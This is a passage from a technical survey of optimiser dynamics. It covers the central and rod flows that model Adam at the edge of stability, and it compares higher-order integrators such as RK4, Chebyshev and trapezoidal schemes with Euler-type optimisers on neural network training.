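Without oscillation, Δ, δ and δₘ are zero, and the equations for m̄ and v are the same as in the uncorrected Adam equation. The mixture in the equation for θ̄ appears because Adam updates m before it moves θ. The important addition is Δ², which lets v respond to the oscillation.

These equations also give the threshold. If δₘ is constant, it equals −Δ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁). Substituting this into the equation for δ, with Δ = Hδ, shows that a steady oscillation requires a preconditioned sharpness of exactly (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)s).

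Adam's central flow replaces the gradient in the equations for θ̄ and m̄ with ∇f + ½∇⟨H, Σ⟩, and the squared gradients in the equation for v with (∇f)² + diag(HΣH). On the one-parameter quadratic, it comes to rest at σ = s(1 − β₁)/(2(1 + β₁)), the amplitude of the cycle that Bock and Weiß found. This cycle appears to be unstable at the default settings, but the central flow can't show this because its equations assume that the balance holds, whether or not it is stable.

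AdamW with weight decay w adds the term −wθ̄ to the equation for the midpoint's motion and multiplies the threshold by 1 − sw/2. For the small fully connected network in the tests, this factor lowers the threshold by only 0.005%.

An earlier version of rod flow, in *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability*, could not follow Adam from stable training into the edge of stability. It also worked only with weaker momentum, and its experiments used β₁ = 0.8 for a fully connected network, 0.5 for a convolutional network and 0.4 for a vision transformer. The rod's length in that version included the steady drift of the parameters as well as their oscillation. Regis and Chewi conjecture that this caused the failure at high β₁, where drift makes up a larger share of the momentum. The new version tracks only the oscillation.

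### Tests at β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999

Regis and Chewi trained three networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images: a fully connected network (MLP), a convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer (ViT). They used full batches, squared loss, bias correction and ε = 10⁻⁷. For the MLP, they started the flows from Adam's own state 1,000 steps before the expected crossing and followed them for 4,000 steps. For the ViT, they started from Adam's state 500 steps before the expected crossing and followed the flows for 2,000 steps. For the CNN, they started 1,000 steps before the preconditioned sharpness levelled off. They compared the flows with the naive flow, the uncorrected Adam equation that replaces each difference between steps with a derivative.

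| | MLP | CNN | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 156,710 | 30,634 | 153,322 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Threshold, 38/s | 3,800,000 | 760,000 | 3,800,000 |
| Adam first crosses the threshold | Step 4,900 | Never | Step 4,500 |
| How much closer the new flows stay to Adam than the naive flow does | 20 to 30 times | About 6 times | 20 to 30 times |

The central flow was only 10–40% further from Adam's iterates than rod flow was. The preconditioned sharpness stayed at or near 38/s under both flows, whereas it kept rising under the naive flow. For AdamW, too, both flows followed the iterates more closely than the naive flow did.

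The CNN is the weakest of these tests. Its preconditioned sharpness levelled off just below 38/s, so the run never entered the unstable range. This may be the exception that Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues saw at very small learning rates. On the MLP and the CNN, the improvement over the naive flow was also much smaller for Adam than for gradient descent.

One reason may be that Adam's oscillation is less regular. Regis and Chewi measured the oscillation frequencies of gradient descent and Adam on the MLP with two sharp directions. Jumping between two points produces a frequency of half a cycle per step. Almost all of the power was close to this frequency for gradient descent, but less than half was for Adam. The rest of Adam's power was spread over nearby lower frequencies, so its oscillation also changes irregularly over tens of steps. Rod flow assumes that consecutive jumps nearly mirror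 each other, which is only partly true for Adam.

The decay factors are Adam's defaults, but the learning rates are 20 to 100 times smaller than the default of 0.001, because Regis and Chewi chose them so that the crossing would come after a few thousand steps. The results show that the flows can be accurate with Adam's default decay factors, but not that they remain accurate at its default learning rate. The central flow's error for gradient descent and RMSProp grows with s.

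The cross-entropy tests covered only gradient descent and RMSProp on the MLP. For gradient descent, rod flow ended twenty times closer to the iterates than gradient flow did, while the central flow was only about twice as close. For RMSProp, both rod flow and the central flow were more than fifty times closer to the iterates than RMSProp's naive flow was.

### The step size selects the region

In the small-step limit, the learning rate only sets how finely the steps follow a fixed curve. At the edge of stability, it also changes the curve. Cohen and colleagues show that gradient descent's central flow is gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/s, with s the learning rate. When the flow reaches the boundary of this region, it loses the outward part of its velocity and moves along the boundary. Raising the learning rate makes each step cover more time and shrinks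 the region that training can visit.

In the two-parameter example, s = 0.01 holds y at 200, while s = 0.005 raises the threshold to 400 and lets the run reach the minimum at y = 220. Halving the step size therefore changes the result rather than approximating the same one more accurately.

For full-batch gradient descent on networks, Cohen and colleagues usually found that a larger learning rate still trained faster as long as it did not diverge. Each step covered more time along the differential equation, and this outweighed the effect of the lower limit on sharpness.

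For RMSProp the boundary depends on v as well as θ, so the flow can stay within it by raising v, moving to a flatter region, or both. In the simplified version with a single v, once training is at the edge, the learning rate sets only the strength of the push towards flatter regions, not the effective step. That push slows progress at first, but the effective step 2/λ is larger in flatter regions, so training speeds up later. To test this, Cohen and colleagues removed only the push from the flow. The altered flow entered sharper regions, took smaller steps and reduced the loss more slowly over the long run. The same happened with full RMSProp.

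So for an adaptive method, sharpness limits the step size, but the learning rate also affects how sharp the surrounding region becomes. Adam's central flow has a boundary of the same kind, with 38/s in place of 2/s, so its learning rate should also influence where training goes. The experiments on RMSProp don't show whether momentum changes how much training gains from flatter regions.

### Cost, proof and random batches

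Simulating these flows takes much more computation than training. Cohen and colleagues have to keep recomputing the top eigenvectors of the Hessian and need third derivatives of the loss, and the time per step grows with the square of the number of unstable directions. This limits the experiments to small networks. They point out that the edge of stability looks the same at larger scales, for instance on ImageNet, and expect the central flow to hold there too. That is reasonable, but nobody has checked it directly. Someone who only wants the smoothed path can estimate it with little extra computation by keeping a running average of the parameters during training.

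The central and rod flows also have no general error bound, unlike gradient flow and the Adam equation. The evidence that they stay close to the iterates comes only from measurements at selected step sizes.

The largest gap between these results and everyday practice is batch noise, since both flows assume exact gradients and most training uses small random batches. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues found similar instability in minibatch training with adaptive methods, especially at larger batch sizes, and confirmed it on transformers for machine translation. However, they claim a precise threshold only for full-batch training.

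According to several studies that Cohen and colleagues cite, small batches push the parameters more strongly towards flatter regions. Noise keeps the parameters moving in every direction, so the third-order term can lower the curvature before the sharpness reaches the full-batch threshold. Oscillation can therefore affect a minibatch run even when the sharpness is below 2/s or 38/s.

The stochastic differential equations for Adam don't fill this gap. The noise vanishes with full batches, and Cohen and colleagues note that the equations for stochastic gradient descent then reduce to gradient flow, which fails to approximate training at the edge of stability. They also doubt that noisy training oscillates around a single smooth path. An equation might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs without predicting the parameters.

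## Replacing Euler with a more accurate integrator

Numerical analysts rarely use Euler's method when they need an accurate solution, because other schemes reach the same accuracy in far fewer steps. Gradient descent and Adam are Euler-type schemes, so a more accurate integrator of the same equations might train networks better, though this doesn't necessarily follow.

The best-known alternatives are Runge–Kutta methods. In each step, they evaluate the velocity at several nearby points and move along a weighted average of these velocities. A method of order q has a local error of order s^(q+1), and Euler has order 1. For gradient flow, the classical fourth-order method, RK4, uses four gradients per step: one at the current point, two at successive estimates of the step's midpoint and one at an estimate of its end. Dherin, Munn and colleagues note in *Learning by solving differential equations*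 (2025) that a Runge–Kutta method of order q always needs at least q gradients per step.

### Stability per gradient

On the quadratic λθ²/2, one RK4 step multiplies θ by

1 − sλ + (sλ)²/2 − (sλ)³/6 + (sλ)⁴/24,

the first five terms of exp(−sλ). At sλ = 1 this is 0.375, very close to the flow's 0.368. But the factor exceeds 1 once sλ passes about 2.785. Euler is stable up to sλ = 2 with one gradient, while RK4 manages only 0.70 per gradient. With the same four gradients, Euler could take four steps and cover almost three times as much time.

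On the stiff loss ½(100x² + y²), RK4 at its best fixed step size takes 167 steps to bring both coordinates to 1% of their starting values. Each step evaluates four gradients, for a total of 668. Gradient descent at its best fixed step size needs 231 gradients, one per step.

Backward Euler avoids the stability limit by solving an equation at every step, but on a non-convex loss it can converge to a point that the flow moves away from. On −μθ²/2, for example, each step multiplies θ by 1/(1 − sμ). When sμ is above 2, this factor is smaller than 1 in size, so the iterates converge to the maximum at θ = 0.

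### Spending gradients on stability instead of accuracy

Extra gradients do allow longer steps if the scheme gives up accuracy. With n gradients per step and z = sλ, any explicit Runge–Kutta method multiplies θ by a polynomial

1 − z + a₂z² + … + aₙzⁿ.

RK4 sets the coefficients to match exp(−z). *Explicit Stabilised Gradient Descent for Faster Strongly Convex Optimisation* (Eftekhari et al., 2018) instead uses the coefficients that keep the polynomial between −1 and 1 over the widest possible range of z. These come from Chebyshev polynomials and give a stability limit of 2n². For n = 2, the polynomial is 1 − z + z²/8, which is stable up to z = 8. A second-order method has z²/2 in place of z²/8 and is stable only up to z = 2.

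| Scheme | Gradients per step | Stable up to sλ | Per gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Runge–Kutta, order 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Runge–Kutta, order 3 | 3 | 2.51 | 0.84 |
| RK4 | 4 | 2.785 | 0.70 |
| Chebyshev, n = 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Chebyshev, n = 4 | 4 | 32 | 8 |

*Explicit stabilized integrators for stiff optimal control problems* (2019) points out that n Euler steps use as many gradients as one Chebyshev step but have a stability interval of length only 2n.

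At some values of z inside the stable range, the Chebyshev polynomial equals 1 or −1, so a step makes no progress there. Eftekhari and colleagues therefore add damping, which shortens the range somewhat. With their suggested damping, the method needs six steps of eight gradients each on the stiff loss. The total of 48 gradients is about the same as the 45 that heavy ball needs. The number of gradients grows as √(L/μ), as it does with momentum, although the method carries no velocity from one step to the next. It requires bounds on the largest and smallest curvature. The loss can also rise partway through a step, since only the end of the step has to be stable.

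The Chebyshev method is only first-order accurate, like Euler, so its advantage owes nothing to following the flow more closely.

*SRKCD* (Stillfjord and Williamson, 2022) extends the method to random batches. It proves that, for strongly convex losses, the expected gap to the minimum falls as 1/k after k iterations. The proof covers Runge–Kutta methods in general but requires small steps, so it doesn't show the benefit of the larger stability range. The evidence for that benefit comes from experiments on a small test problem and an image classifier.

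### Runge–Kutta methods for momentum

For momentum, accuracy can improve the proven rate. Zhang, Mokhtari and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Runge-Kutta Discretization Achieves Acceleration*, start from a relative of Nesterov's equation,

θ″ + [(2p + 1)/t]θ′ + p²t^(p−2)∇f(θ) = 0,

whose loss falls as 1/tᵖ. They begin at t = 1 to avoid the pole at zero and take N steps of size h with a Runge–Kutta method of order q. The N local errors add up to about Nh^(q+1). To keep this sum bounded, h can be at most of order N^(−1/(q+1)), so the elapsed time Nh grows as N^(q/(q+1)). The resulting bound on the loss gap is of order

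N^(−pq/(q+1)).

For p = 2, a second-order method converges at a rate of N^(−4/3) in the number of steps N, and RK4 at N^(−8/5). Both improve on gradient descent's 1/N, and higher orders approach Nesterov's 1/N² without reaching it. RK4 uses four gradients per step, so its bound is about nine times larger when N counts gradients instead of steps. A ninth-order method would take 16 gradients per step.

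The theorem requires the loss to be convex and q + 2 times differentiable, with bounded higher derivatives, whereas Nesterov's method needs only a Lipschitz gradient. For p above 2, the loss must also be flat near its minimum, meaning that its lower derivatives vanish fast enough as the loss approaches its minimum value. The loss ‖Ax − b‖₄⁴, the sum of the fourth powers of the residuals, meets this condition with p = 4 if the residuals can all be zero, and RK4 then has a rate of N^(−16/5). This rate can beat the 1/k² limit for gradient methods because that limit is for smooth convex losses in general. On a flat loss, the vanishing curvature offsets the sped-up time in the differential equation, so the steps stay stable.

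In tests on a ten-parameter quadratic with p = 2, Euler eventually became unstable, while RK4 converged at a rate of about 1/N², faster than the rate proved for it. Setting p above 2 made the method diverge on the quadratic. On the quartic loss, a second-order method with a larger p converged faster than Nesterov's method. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not fully explain acceleration and that some constants in their bound are loose.

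### Symplectic integrators

A mechanical system without friction conserves energy. Symplectic integrators preserve the geometric structure behind this conservation, so their energy error tends to stay small over long runs. *On Symplectic Optimization* applies such an integrator to the accelerated equations of Wibisono and colleagues. The system these equations describe loses energy, so Betancourt, Jordan and Wilson treat time as an extra coordinate with its own energy, which restores a conserved quantity.

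The integrator is leapfrog, which updates the momentum for half a step, the position for a full step, and then the momentum for another half step. The last gradient of one step is also the first gradient of the next, so leapfrog achieves second-order accuracy with only one new gradient evaluation per step.

On a quadratic with 50 parameters and a time step of 0.1, leapfrog initially converged at the same rate as the stable scheme of Wibisono and colleagues, which uses two gradients per step. Closer to the minimum, the older scheme began to converge exponentially and overtook leapfrog. When the time step was raised to 0.25, the older scheme diverged but leapfrog did not. Betancourt, Jordan and Wilson attribute the older scheme's exponential convergence to an extra gradient-descent step. Adding a similar step to leapfrog made it converge exponentially too, but it was then no longer exactly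 symplectic.

The construction does not require a convex loss, but the convergence rates of the underlying equation do, and there is no proof that leapfrog keeps those rates. The experiment also did not include the ordinary two-line version of Nesterov's method. Leapfrog has less advantage over heavy ball than the comparison suggests. Without friction, leapfrog and heavy ball's semi-implicit Euler scheme visit the same positions if their starting velocities differ by half of one step's change in velocity, so heavy ball already has most of leapfrog's stability.

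Later work on these methods has looked for improvements other than a more accurate integrator. Duruisseaux and Leok (2022), in *Practical Perspectives on Symplectic Accelerated Optimization*, found that restarting the momentum reduces oscillations and makes the algorithms easier to tune. *Adaptive Momentum and Nonlinear Damping for Neural Network Training* (2026) builds optimisers by splitting an equation into parts with simple solutions. Second-order splittings exist, but it uses a first-order one because it is simple and takes little computation per step.

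### A second-order version of Adam

Bhattacharjee, Popov and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Adaptive Moment Estimation (ADAM) stochastic optimizer*, replace Adam's implicit-explicit Euler scheme with a second-order one based on the trapezoidal rule. Each step has four stages:

1. Compute the gradient at θ and the resulting rates of change of m and v.
2. Make a trial move of θ with the old m and v, and compute a second gradient there.
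3. Update m and v with the average of their rates at the two points.
4. Move θ with the average of the old velocity, −m/√(v + ε), and the new one.

Like Adam, the trapezoidal scheme does not require solving an equation at any stage, but it uses two gradients per step instead of one. The extra gradient does not allow longer steps. On a quadratic with v held constant and β₁ = 0.9, the scheme is stable until s times the preconditioned sharpness reaches about 36, compared with 38 for Adam, so its longest stable step per gradient is about half of Adam's.

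Bhattacharjee and colleagues tuned the settings by grid search, averaged over 20 random starts and plotted the loss against the number of gradient evaluations, which makes the comparison fair. The trapezoidal scheme ended with a lower loss than Adam on a small network that predicts the chaotic Lorenz system. It also did slightly better late in training on a curve-fitting problem with a five-layer network and on separating two spirals.

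The gains disappeared on image data. With 6,000 MNIST images, the scheme's training loss was slightly worse than Adam's in the tuned run, and both reached 94.7% accuracy. The scheme had no advantage with the convolutional network VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Schemes of even higher order did not perform consistently well.

### Tests on neural networks

Dherin and colleagues tried plain RK4 on standard image tasks, changing only its learning rate and batch size. The other optimisers had highly tuned settings:

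| Task | Usual optimiser | Its test accuracy | RK4 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected network | Adam | 96.64% | 96.88% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | Momentum | 97.10% | 96.78% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | Momentum | 81.89% | 78.81% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | NAdamW | 78.5% | 61.2% |

Both runs in each pair took the same number of steps, so RK4 computed four times as many gradients. The gap on ImageNet is large partly because the remaining settings suited the other optimiser. Dherin and colleagues then improved RK4 on simple tasks by adding an AdaGrad-like denominator, a learning rate that adapts to curvature, or momentum. The denominator and momentum are also the main ingredients of Adam.

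Gogikar (2026), in *Adaptive Runge-Kutta Step Control Buys Training Loss, Not Generalization*, fed a third-order Runge–Kutta average of gradients into Adam and controlled the step size automatically, as differential-equation software commonly does. Every method in the comparison used the same number of gradients. With random batches of MNIST images, the Runge–Kutta version reached 97.3% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for ordinary Adam. With full batches of 1,024 images, where an accurate integrator should do best, ordinary Adam's training loss was 2.4 to 3.4 times lower.

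The step-size control had no effect. Its error estimate was always so small that the step size rose to its upper limit, and changing the tolerance a hundredfold made no difference. Gogikar fixed the control by rejecting steps with large errors, measuring the error of the actual Adam update, and raising the upper limit. The full-batch training loss then fell to 0.0000025, about 27 times lower than in Adam's best run.

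This improvement came from the step-size schedule, which started with small steps and lengthened them later, rather than from the integrator's accuracy. A Runge–Kutta method that followed gradient flow itself, without Adam's averages, never beat Adam. Keeping the step size fixed at the repaired method's final value gave a loss of 0.19. An ordinary learning-rate schedule might do the same for Adam with one gradient per step, but Gogikar did not run that control. The repaired method was also sensitive to its initial step size, and its test accuracy was about 89%, compared with 90.3% for well-tuned Adam.

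Another option is to use an accurate solver only occasionally. *FlowAdam* (2026) describes a version of Adam that does this, but each call to the solver typically requires 8 to 12 gradient evaluations, the same number as 8 to 12 Adam steps.

### Does the discretisation error help or hurt?

An optimiser should reach as low a loss as possible for a given amount of computation. Following gradient flow more closely helps only if the flow is an efficient path to low loss, and often it isn't. The flow moves slowly along flat directions, and on neural networks it usually enters ever sharper regions, where following it takes more computation. With s = 0.01, gradient descent holds the sharpness near 200. If the flow's sharpness rose to 2,000, RK4 would need steps below 0.0014 and would use about 29 gradients to cover the time that gradient descent covers with one.

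The best evidence that Euler's error can help is that gradient descent reaches flatter minima than gradient flow, and that RMSProp's central flow trained more slowly without its push towards flatter regions. But flatness does not guarantee better test accuracy. Dherin and colleagues found that RK4 generalised worse than Adam with large batches but better with small ones. They suggest that RK4 lacks the helpful bias of Euler's error, and that batch noise supplies a similar bias when batches are small. This is plausible, but RK4 and Adam differ in much more than their integration error. Comparing RK4 with plain gradient descent would test this better.

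However, Gogikar found that at a learning rate of 0.003, the unrepaired Runge–Kutta version of Adam had a higher training loss than ordinary Adam but was about 0.5 percentage points more accurate on test images, with all ten random seeds. The effect disappeared at a learning rate of 0.001, and RMSProp did at least as well with a third as many gradient evaluations per step.

Euler's discretisation error does harm when it makes a run diverge or keeps it from settling, but a higher-order integrator is a poor remedy for either. Adam already resists divergence. *Asymptotic stability properties and a priori bounds for Adam* (2025) proves that Adam stays bounded at any learning rate for a class of strongly convex problems with noise. The trapezoidal scheme also would not let Adam settle at the minimum of a quadratic when ε is negligible, because the preconditioned sharpness would still rise to the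 stability threshold, which is about 36/s instead of Euler's 38/s. Lowering the learning rate shrinks the remaining oscillation without computing any extra gradients.

Small batches further weaken the case for a more accurate integrator. An integrator that computes four gradients on one batch follows the flow of that batch's loss more precisely, but the next batch has a different loss and a different flow. Averaging four gradients from separate batches would instead halve the noise for the same computation.
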